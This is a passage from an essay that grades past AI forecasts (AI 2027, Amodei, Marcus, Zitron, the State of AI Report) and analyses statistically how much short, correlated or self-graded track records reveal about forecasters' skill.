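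These differences matter because the authors use the multiplier to adjust their later dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. If reality kept moving at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, the dates would be:

| Pace | Basis | Start of this period | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | December 2029 |
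| 65% | February 2026 grade | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of individual predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they pushed the dates implied by a 65% pace later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, newer data had raised their preliminary estimate of the pace to about 75%. In October, Todd gave a range of 70% to 90%, based on a later update from the AI Futures Project. He adds that *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

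The low grade for 2025 was therefore a poor guide to 2026. In February, Lifland's median for full automation of coding was in the early 2030s, but by November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A pace below 100% is also less of a failure because, as Todd notes, the scenario described what its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median.

### Two mistakes that made forecasts too slow

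In the same review, Todd graded his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued in an article that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and had projected where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026. About three of these projections are on track, and three or four were too low. His forecasts were also too low in his two clear misses on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. For LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% a year earlier.

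He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Cotra's 24-hour median was a similar compromise. Progress then followed the fast trend. Giving each trend its own probability would have put more weight on this outcome.

Todd's other mistake was to think about benchmark scores in percentage points. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not to one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the first two gains are 0.7 and 0.8, while the last is 0.2. Someone who saw a benchmark score go from 2% to 4% and expected it to gain another two points would have been far too cautious.

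Todd writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. His forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 seems on track, but the deadline was only about eight months away, so it was an easier test. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high.

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the past 18 months. He chose which forecasts to compare, and the conclusion supports the case he made in 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an earlier period. She collected 12 predictions about 2025 from posts and interviews and graded one as correct, one as partly correct and ten as false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI.

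Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd's comparison relies heavily on panels, whose members answer the same questions whether or not they expect anything dramatic. It also covers a different period, which includes most of 2026.

Grading a forecast as true or false can hide how close it was. In one prediction that proved false, Taylor gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. If the solution announced in September 2026 holds up, that forecast was about nine months early, while the median answer in the survey of AI researchers was about 28 years late.

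### Were company leaders only a little too optimistic?

Todd makes an exception for company leaders, who he says were mostly slightly too optimistic. He writes that someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". That corresponds to a pace multiplier between a third and one.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In March 2025 he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. The 12-month forecast can't really be wrong, because he said only that this may happen. The 90% forecast is fairly confident and has a deadline of September 2025, but he didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

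| Time | Share of code written by AI | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" at Anthropic | Amodei |
| October 2025 | About 50% of the code Anthropic adds to its shared codebases | Ryan Greenblatt |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% at Anthropic | A company spokesperson |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" at Anthropic | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code |
| January 2026 | About 29% of Python functions by US programmers on the site GitHub | A study in *Science* |

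The January figures come from Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Greenblatt's estimate comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He thinks the share would be closer to 90% if it included scripts that people run once and discard.

The forecast failed by a wide margin for the software industry as a whole. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it after six months, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code in finished products.

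For Anthropic alone, the forecast was too optimistic about timing but not absurd. Greenblatt expected it to come true after nine to 15 months instead of three to six, and the top of the spokesperson's range was 90% after ten months. That delay fits Todd's rule. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction after a year, expecting it to look ridiculous, but judged that Amodei's main fault was oversimplifying.

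Amodei was less reliable about the result than about the trend. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and he limited it to "many teams" only when the interviewer followed up. Greenblatt points out that Amodei had reasons to suggest both that his forecast had come true and that AI was advancing quickly. Greenblatt had a smaller stake himself, because he had predicted that Amodei would be wrong. He estimates that he would have beaten Amodei by slightly more than one bit, meaning he would have given what happened a little over twice the probability Amodei did.

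Even if the forecast had clearly come true, it would have shown little about AI's usefulness, because AI can easily produce large amounts of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Greenblatt guessed that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, and Anthropic's staff had reported productivity gains of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably already writing most of their code.

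Other leaders' statements give mixed results:

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false, according to Taylor |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | "World-class" AI mathematicians likely within a year | 2026 | Roughly right |
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence in 2025, or else in 2026 "for sure" | End of 2026 | Open |
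| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may handle most or all of software engineering in six to 12 months | January 2027 | Open |

Todd writes that Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Predictions about AI agents in ordinary jobs did worse. In early 2025, Marc Benioff of Salesforce promised an imminent "digital labor revolution". Newport reports in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that it didn't come that year, and gives the example of an OpenAI agent that spent 14 minutes failing to choose from a drop-down menu.

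Todd's rule describes some of these statements well, but a threefold range excludes very little when the original forecast was long. Musk's 2024 prediction covered about 20 months, so the rule would allow until 2029 for it to come true. The rule is therefore useful mainly for promises about the next few months. It also works better for software and mathematics than for jobs where an agent must deal with ordinary websites and people.

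### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an essay, Amodei also described these systems as able to work alone for days or weeks and run in millions of copies.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, Greenblatt said he would call this prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of three things: fully automate AI research, automate the scientific research that people can do remotely at most companies, or automate most remote white-collar jobs. He assumed Anthropic meant a probability of around 50%, because its wording varied between "we expect" and "could", and he put his own at about 6%.

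Anthropic had published few predictions for the period in between. Greenblatt therefore took the timeline of *AI 2027* and compressed it to 60% of its length, to show what 2026 should look like if the company was right:

| Date | Engineering tasks at an AI company that AI usually completes | Engineers' speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Those that take an engineer a day | 1.8× |
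| June 2026 | Those that take two weeks | Almost 3× |
| September 2026 | Those that take many months | About 5× |
| December 2026 | All research engineering | Not needed for the work |

Progress is far behind this schedule when measured by task length, at least at OpenAI. In October its agents completed only 35% of tasks that take researchers four to eight hours, so they hadn't reached the schedule's level for March. The evidence on speed is closer to the schedule. People in METR's spring survey thought AI had made them about three times as fast, though METR distrusts such estimates. Anthropic's prediction could still come true, but that would now take a very large jump within a few months.

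Greenblatt himself underestimated some of the progress. He calculated that METR's long-run trend would lead to an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and METR published a figure slightly above that in May. He also argued that models wouldn't become capable enough in the next year to speed up AI research greatly. METR now thinks Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. If the prediction fails, his 6% will score much better than a forecast of 50%, but that won't show he was right about 2026 as a whole.

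### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, publishes predictions every year. He made 25 for 2025, which he divided in *Review of past predictions* into 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

That is an excellent hit rate, but nine of the 17 predictions were mainly that something would continue, such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or weak regulation in the United States. A forecast of no change would have done about as well on those. Others are hard to grade. Marcus predicted that AI agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases", but supporters and critics could disagree about whether programming is a narrow use.

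His most precise forecast, which Taylor graded as correct, was that no AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. His self-assessment gives no total for his medium-confidence predictions, but he did worse on at least one of them. He thought 2025 could well be the year when valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in the spring to $500 billion in October.

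Marcus also judged his predictions for 2024 largely right, partly because OpenAI had released nothing it called GPT-5. But the first reasoning models came out that year, and Epoch AI found that progress sped up that spring. His test was clear, but it didn't capture the change that mattered. He admits he was "flat out wrong" about investors, having doubted that OpenAI would manage another large funding round.

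Marcus has an interest in his own record, since subscribers support his writing. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* summarises an outside analysis by davegoldblatt, in which Claude and ChatGPT checked 2,218 claims that Marcus had made since 2022. They found him most accurate in specific, technical criticism of AI systems. Identifying problems in current systems is a different skill from predicting how long those problems will last. Todd reports that Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy".

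The technology writer Ed Zitron has a much worse record. When Google forecast that its Gemini assistant would reach 500 million users by the end of the year, Zitron said the number was so unrealistic that Google should fire its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million users. In November 2024 he described Meta as "kind of a dying company", and Meta's revenue grew 22% the next year.

These examples come from *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* by Luu, a programmer who has also criticised futurists for expecting too much. Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read the original posts and left out claims that couldn't be disproved. He says he has no particular financial interest in AI companies beyond index funds and some small early investments. His tone is hostile, but that doesn't affect his main argument, which is that someone as certain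 as Zitron sounds should almost never be wrong.

### Sixty-nine predictions without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review that makes up to ten predictions for the next 12 months, has the longest of these records. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

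Counting half credit, the authors did best on what AI companies would do (75%) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each), though each of these topics had only four predictions. Many of their misses were about things that happened later than they predicted. For example, in 2018 they expected Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers to become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They graded this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

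Partial hits have become more common. They made up 8 of the first 59 grades, but 5 of the 10 for predictions made in 2025. The success rate for those 10 predictions is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The authors grade their own predictions and benefit from a good record, although they publish a reason for every grade so that readers can disagree.

Nobody can test the authors' calibration, because they don't attach probabilities to their predictions. They say that most of the events were unlikely. Their 33 hits would be impressive if each event had a 25% chance, since about 17 hits would be expected, but poor if each had a 75% chance, since about 52 would be expected. Their overall hit rate of 48% also doesn't help much in judging individual predictions. Their list for 2027 includes an AI-led cyberattack that steals a leading company's complete model and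 an official launch of cyberdefence products by American AI companies, which few people would consider equally likely.

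## How much does a short track record show about a forecaster?

Suppose a forecaster has made five claims about AI and four came true. If the questions were independent, someone who is right 80% of the time would get at least four right with probability

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.74

Someone who is right 60% of the time has a 0.34 probability of getting at least four of five forecasts right, and someone who is right half the time has a 0.19 probability. How much this record shows also depends on how common good forecasters are. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time is 2.6 times as likely to get exactly four of five right as one who is right half the time. If those were the only two kinds of forecaster and were equally common, someone who got exactly four right would have a 72% chance of being the better kind. If only one forecaster in ten were the better kind, the chance would be 23%.

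### How many questions does it take?

One way to separate 80% reliability from 60% is to set a pass mark between them and count how often each forecaster would end up on the wrong side:

| Independent questions | Pass mark | 60% forecaster passes | 80% forecaster fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 26% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 60 | 43 | 4% | 4% |

It therefore takes about 60 questions to make both mistakes unlikely. Even then, a hit rate depends on how hard the questions were, so Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues for comparing forecasters with each other.

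Comparing two forecasters' probabilities on the same questions also takes a long time. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) considers events that each have a 50% chance. A forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off has an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than someone who knows the true chances, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by 0.1. Over N questions, the effect of luck on the average score shrinks to 0.1/√N. The worse forecaster still gets the better score about 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% over 400.

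MacKay also gives a rule for real forecasters, whose true error nobody knows. If two people's probabilities typically differ by δ, a gap between their average Brier scores is probably more than luck when it exceeds

2δ / √N

For 100 questions and a typical difference of 10 points, the gap must exceed 0.02. That is a large gap, since according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the gap of 0.017 between superforecasters and the best language model in October 2025 represented about a year of progress by the models.

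AI systems can avoid this problem by answering many questions. A person who publishes ten forecasts a year would need ten years to reach 100. ForecastBench ranks a new system provisionally once at least 225 of its questions have resolved, which the Forecasting Research Institute says usually takes about ten days. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,417 questions about past events, which AI agents answer using only a fixed collection of older documents. The researchers report that the set can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score.

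Long track records do show skill. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, note growing evidence that people with very accurate records tend to stay accurate. But their data come from a geopolitical tournament, whose questions are more varied than a typical set of questions about AI.

### Why eleven AI questions may count as three

The calculations so far assume independent questions, but a single fast year can prove bullish forecasters right on many AI questions at once. If the results on any two questions have an average correlation of r, the average of n results varies by luck as much as the average of

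n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of questions. The 2025 AI Digest survey had 11 questions. With r at 0.3, they count as 11/4, or 2.75.

| Questions in one year | Effective number if r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so adding questions about the same year soon stops helping. At r = 0.3, a forecaster who answered 11 questions a year would need about 22 years to match 60 independent questions. Answering hundreds a year would only shorten this to about 18 years. Both figures assume that years are independent of each other, which is optimistic for AI.

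The value of 0.3 is an illustration. Epoch AI suggests that scores on the survey's five benchmarks rise together because they reflect the same underlying capability, which points to a high correlation between forecast errors. But some of the median forecasts for 2025 were too high and others too low, so that year's errors were far from perfectly correlated.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes some of the shared luck, because a surprising result hurts both. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses this method to compare AI systems precisely, but its tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate confidence. For AI forecasts, the comparison does not remove the large shared effect of how fast AI progresses that year. If one forecaster is more bullish than the other on every question, a fast year favours that forecaster throughout.

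In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show how forecasters can exploit such a shared cause by betting on it. Suppose a year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of 100 milestones has an 80% chance in a fast year and a 20% chance in a slow one. An honest forecaster gives every milestone 50% and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler gives every milestone 80% and can expect a score of 0.16 in a fast year but 0.52 in a slow one. The gambler does worse on average but wins by about 0.09 half the time, which is more than the 0.06 that MacKay's rule requires for 100 independent questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that one lucky bet can't decide all the results.

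### Luck at the top of a field of 421

If 421 people each tossed a coin to answer ten independent yes-or-no questions, four or five of them would probably get at least nine right. The chance that someone got all ten right would be about one in three. Extreme results are even more common when the questions are correlated, because a person who correctly guesses the pace of AI progress that year gets many answers right.

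The 2025 survey had this many respondents. Epoch AI reports that Ajeya Cotra came third and that Peter Wildeford, who regularly places near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. Given their earlier work, skill is more likely to explain their ranks than it would be for an unknown person with the same rank. But third place alone can't show that Cotra was a better forecaster than whoever came 30th.

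Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical probabilities, so their scores were nearly identical too. A few of the many less accurate entrants scored higher because their errors happened to move their probabilities towards the actual outcomes.

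The result depends on some forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, the better entrants won more often, though still less often than one might expect. He also assumed that people's errors were independent, while real forecasters read the same news and often err together. The superforecasters also stayed highly accurate for two more years, across hundreds of questions, whereas merely lucky winners would have fallen back towards the average.

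Testing many forecasters to find one who beats a standard creates the same problem. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) analyses 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, nearly all of them AI systems, and asks whether any did better than the market price they saw. With that many tests at the 5% level, about 26 could pass by luck. After Dominus allowed for this, none beat the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

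### Selected and self-graded records

Leaving out a few misses can make a record of random guesses look excellent. Someone who predicts ten coin tosses has a 62% chance of getting at least five right, and can then claim five successes out of five by leaving out the other predictions. This needn't be dishonest, since people remember their successes and journalists quote whoever was right last time.

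Selection bias is worst for surprising events. Suppose 100 forecasters try to predict an upheaval that happens one year in 20. Ten of them predict it every year, and each of the other 90 has a one in ten chance of predicting it in a year when it happens. When it does happen, about 19 forecasters will have predicted it, and more than half of them will be the ten who predict it every year and are wrong 19 years out of 20.

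Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because people who rely on intuition make extreme predictions more often than people who use all the available information. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes their evidence from three years of interest-rate and inflation forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*. The experts with the most celebrated successes performed worst over the long term.

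AI may be a partial exception, because extreme outcomes have been common recently and bold forecasters have been right repeatedly. To find out whether someone is merely bold, a reviewer has to look at everything that person predicted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the probability given instead of by what happened. For example, if a forecaster gave a 5% chance to AI solving the Millennium Prize problem that it now seems to have solved, a reviewer would check how often the events that forecaster gave a 5% chance happened. Checking only who predicted the solution rewards anyone who gives high probabilities to everything.

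Grading one's own forecasts adds a bias that more questions won't remove. Suppose a fifth of a forecaster's claims have debatable outcomes and the forecaster counts them all as hits. If 60% of the remaining claims are right, the published hit rate is 68%. An ordinary example of a debatable outcome is the State of AI Report's prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The report counted this as a hit because Kimi K3 came first on a web development ranking, while noting that the lead was neither overall nor lasting. The grade fits the wording, but a reader who took the prediction to be about the best general model might have disagreed.

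### Does short-run accuracy carry over to longer forecasts?

People study one-year forecasts partly to learn whom to trust on questions that take decades to resolve. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

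This doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, because nobody knows yet which long-run estimates are right. The tournament could also have missed a real correlation between skill and views on risk. If the true correlation were 0.3 but only 30% of the variation in accuracy scores reflected skill, the measured correlation would be about 0.16. That would be hard to detect with 169 participants, because luck alone often produces correlations of 0.08. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will have, and experts gave 9%.

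In the 2025 AI Digest survey, Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. The first group forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but scored −0.014 on average, while the second scored +0.059. That difference is tiny on a leaderboard where scores ran from about −6 to 2, and it would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

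Benchmark results may not settle this disagreement, however many there are. As Epoch AI explains, someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they doubt that benchmark scores are a good guide to AI's ability to replace human workers. This is an important difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. The survey also provides almost no evidence about the judgement of people who expect such machines in 2070, because 90% of its respondents expected them by 2040.

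*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies the same two obstacles to forecasting catastrophic risks: feedback is slow, and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, notes that AGI forecasting has no stock of resolved forecasts for checking calibration. It recommends tournaments on intermediate milestones. These would help most if the milestones included points that people like Lifland and Erdil disagree on, such as how much real work AI does once it scores well on tests.

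### Should past underestimates push later forecasts up?

If a group has repeatedly underestimated AI, it seems reasonable to raise its next forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that AGI forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, with one large expert survey moving 13 years in a single year. This is a further reason to raise the forecast, because people who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now.

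But the forecasters may already have learned from their mistakes, in which case a second correction would go too far. FrontierMath forecasts in the 2025 survey overshot in this way after OpenAI announced o3.

The contests in the earlier sections allow a rough test of whether past errors help correct later forecasts. The four median forecasts for June 2022 were too low by an average of 0.58 log-odds, counting the one overestimate as negative. Raising all four of the 2025 survey's percentage forecasts by that amount would have improved the ones for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened the ones for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and the average size of the errors would have stayed at 0.54. The same correction would have raised the expert panel's 2026 FrontierMath forecast from 32% to 46%, still far below the 94% that models reached.

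These were different groups, and a correction makes more sense when the same person keeps making the same mistake. Its size should depend on how much evidence there is. If persistent bias and random error are both roughly normally distributed, the best correction is the forecaster's average past error multiplied by

m / (m + k)

where m is the effective number of questions and k is the variance of the random error on one question divided by the variance of persistent bias across forecasters. If a typical bias is half as large as the random error, k is 4. Eleven independent questions would then justify correcting for 73% of the average error. At a correlation of 0.3 they count as 2.75, which justifies only 41%.

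The correction also applies only to forecasts that share the cause of the earlier errors, so past underestimates of benchmark scores are no reason to raise forecasts of public concern about AI.

### A confident claim about an unprecedented event

Consider a forecaster with an excellent record on benchmarks who is nearly certain that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive next year. The claim combines several steps. A reader might think there is an 80% chance that benchmark trends will continue, a 50% chance that such progress would be enough for AI to replace the best human research team, and a 75% chance that nobody deliberately slows development. Together, these give

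0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 30%

The forecaster's record is good evidence about the first step, whether the trends will continue. Even if it made the reader certain that they will, the total probability would rise only to 37.5%. To accept a probability of 90%, the reader would also need reasons to trust the forecaster's judgment about what benchmark scores mean in practice and what governments and companies will do.

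Good calibration on benchmarks doesn't close this gap by itself. Forecasters can extrapolate from past benchmark scores, and someone whose 90% forecasts about benchmarks come true nine times in ten may have no similar experience forecasting events that have never happened. The record does suggest that the forecaster follows the evidence closely and uses probabilities carefully, which is a good reason to examine the argument for the other steps.

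One event next year will provide too little evidence to settle which of two forecasters is better. For example, one forecaster might give the event a 90% chance and the other 45%. If it occurs, the evidence favours the more confident forecaster by a factor of two (90/45). If it doesn't, the evidence favours the more cautious one by a factor of 5.5 (55/10).

### What a forecaster should publish

Forecasters can build an informative record much faster by choosing questions on which they disagree with others. If a forecaster is right about the probabilities and a rival is off by δ, the expected gap in their Brier scores is δ², while luck contributes at most δ/√N. The gap is therefore twice as large as typical luck after

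N = 4 / δ²

questions. A disagreement of 10 percentage points takes 400 independent questions to settle, but one of 30 points takes only about 45. The disagreements should not all go in the same direction, since someone who is more bullish than everyone else on all 45 has mostly made one bet on the pace of progress.

Forecasters can also separate their view of the overall pace from their views on everything else. They could first forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index, then say what they expect on each other question if the index rises by 10, 15 or 25 points. After the year ends, a scorer can use the answers for the rise closest to the actual one. If this lowered the correlation between questions from 0.3 to 0.1, eleven questions would count as 5.5 independent questions instead of 2.75. Quarterly deadlines would also help if the forecaster makes new predictions each quarter, although fast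 progress in one quarter often continues into the next.

Some of the questions should concern things that AI has never done, such as completing a particular kind of project without help. After 50 such questions have resolved, a reader can check how often the events happened when the forecaster gave them a 20% or an 80% chance. That record is more relevant to judging the forecaster's major claim about next year than another set of forecasts of benchmark scores.

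The list of forecasts must be complete and dated, and someone other than the forecaster should keep and grade it. Cotra recorded her forecasts for 2025 in a survey run by others, as she notes on Planned Obsolescence, so she couldn't later drop the ones that failed. People who adjust their forecasts for past bias should publish both the original and adjusted figures, because scoring both is the only way to learn whether the adjustment helped.
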